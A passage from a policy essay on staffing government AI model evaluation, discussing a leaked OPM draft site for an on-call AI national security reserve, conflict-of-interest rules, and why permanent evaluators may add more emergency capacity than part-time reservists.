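Officials can bring in company experts without hiring them. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement at the National Security Agency, involving Anthropic engineers, in which AI specialists with security clearances help evaluate and strengthen commercial models for national security work. In the journal's view, the June directive extends this approach more widely. Such specialists would respond very quickly, but they would have a conflict of interest if the failing model were their employer's.

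### The leaked "AI emergency" site

On December 1, OPM, the federal hiring agency, accidentally published a draft recruitment website and then took it down. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), which relies on screenshots and interviews from The Washington Sun, compares the project to DOGE, the cost-cutting effort Elon Musk led. The site describes an on-call reserve, not the new permanent body the headline suggests, and an OPM spokesperson said it reflected the president's summer order to gather outside AI talent. The reserve is almost certainly the AI National Security Strategic Reserve from the June directive.

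The draft settles several things the directive left open. Members would keep their day jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be American citizens with security clearances, and would probably serve as Special Government Employees, the status the Institute for Law & AI had suggested for its corps. Officials said members would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. OPM was still working out the detailed conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials.

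This is the closest plan yet to the proposed standing reserve, but its members may not work as evaluators. The draft says they would help federal leaders "understand where advanced models are reliable, where they fail". An evaluator would be good at explaining that, but briefing a general is a different job from spending a week in a developer's logs. The ban on advising about one's own employer would let someone from Anthropic investigate an OpenAI model if OpenAI agreed, but OpenAI seems to have little reason to agree.

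Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told The Washington Sun that outside advisers would be only a "band aid", because part-time volunteers often fall short when agencies have no skilled staff of their own to spot the weak points. The timing supports this argument. The day before the leak, federal cyber officials had reported automated AI attacks on government networks, and an agency that has lost its specialists may not know what to ask a volunteer to do about them.

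### What the reserve's defenders can say

Most of this supports building permanent teams first, but it is less clearly a reason not to have a reserve later, because no government can employ enough people to meet demand in its worst week.

Extra permanent staff tend to end up doing ordinary work. The hypothetical institute with 40 evaluators had only four to spare. If it hired 20 more and kept them as busy as the rest, it would have six to spare. It would need 200 to have 20 free at any moment. The institute could drop some tests during an emergency, as OpenAI did when it moved staff to safety work in the summer. But a serious incident is also when officials would most want to know whether the next model due for release has the same fault.

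Embedded teams are similarly limited in capacity. Six people at Anthropic may be enough for one investigation there, but they can't also help a power company whose system was built on the same model, and that company would need help too.

A reserve could supply those extra people, but an agency could use only as many as its permanent staff could direct. Suppose one experienced evaluator can direct four reservists (an invented ratio). An agency that can spare two evaluators can then use eight reservists, so if 34 turn up, 26 will have no one to direct them. An agency that can spare eight evaluators can use nearly all of them. For a team as small as the American centre, hiring a few more permanent staff would therefore increase surge capacity more than adding another 100 people to the reserve.

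The embedded programmes could also be the basis for a cheaper kind of reserve. OpenAI must approve every person Transluce sends, and such checks cause most of the delay for a newcomer. When a company approves six assessors, it could approve another 12 from the same organisation and let them practise on its systems for a day or two each year. The extra 12 would keep doing their ordinary evaluation work and, in an emergency, join their embedded colleagues, who could brief them on the first morning. The company could still refuse to let them in unless the law required it to give them access.
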